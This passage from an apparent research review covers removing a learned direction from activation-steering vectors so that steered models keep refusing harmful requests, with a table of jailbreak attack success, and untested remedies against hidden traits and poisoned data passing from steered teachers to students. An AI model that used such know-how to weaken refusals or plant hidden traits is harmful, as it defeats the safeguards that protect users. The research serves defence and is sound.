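Developers can also try to remove the harmful part of a steering vector before using it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues had linked the safety damage from steering to overlap with the refusal direction, so subtracting that direction is an obvious remedy. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that it helps only a little. They instead search for a direction r of length 1 and remove it from the vector v:

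v* = v − (r · v)r.

If v is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), v* is (3, 0). They choose r to make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one, while keeping its text close to what the original vector produces and not increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows attack success in per cent, averaged over seven kinds of attack and over vectors for three traits: corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness.

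| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The cleaned vectors kept 88 to 113 per cent of the intended effect on average. Over-refusal on XSTest was at most 3.2 points higher than without steering. Without the limits, over-refusal rose by 50 points in a test on Llama.

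Li and Kasneci tested models while steering them, but did not train students on the resulting text. A student would probably learn the cleaned vector like any other, so the trace would remain but might do less harm. The method suits developers who steer towards warmer refusals, but is much less suitable for steering a model to produce harmful answers, because those answers depend on the part of the vector that weakens refusal.

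### Remedies that are plausible but untested

Including human-written examples would preserve subjects that the features miss, and it should weaken hidden traces by diluting them. The closest tests used other kinds of clean data. Schrodi and colleagues report that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses transfer. Prasanna and colleagues replaced up to 20 per cent of the biased teacher's data with the unbiased student's own answers, which reduced the preference but also the gain in mathematics. However, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean data can make harmful training data more effective.

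A second model could supply additional features and anchor texts, or check the new examples. Some evidence suggests this could reduce blind spots. Features from another model improved toxicity classifiers, and averaging risk scores from three models worked well in one of the DataShield filters. A second model is unlikely to find hidden traces, however, because a model with different weights may be unable to detect them.

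Weaker steering should preserve more variety and leave fewer hidden traces. The harmonic-mean rule, which balances the clarity of a fault against coherence and variety, already tends to reject the strongest settings. König and colleagues saw no clear loss of safety in students of mildly steered teachers, but nobody has measured how weak the steering must be before a student stops learning the vector.
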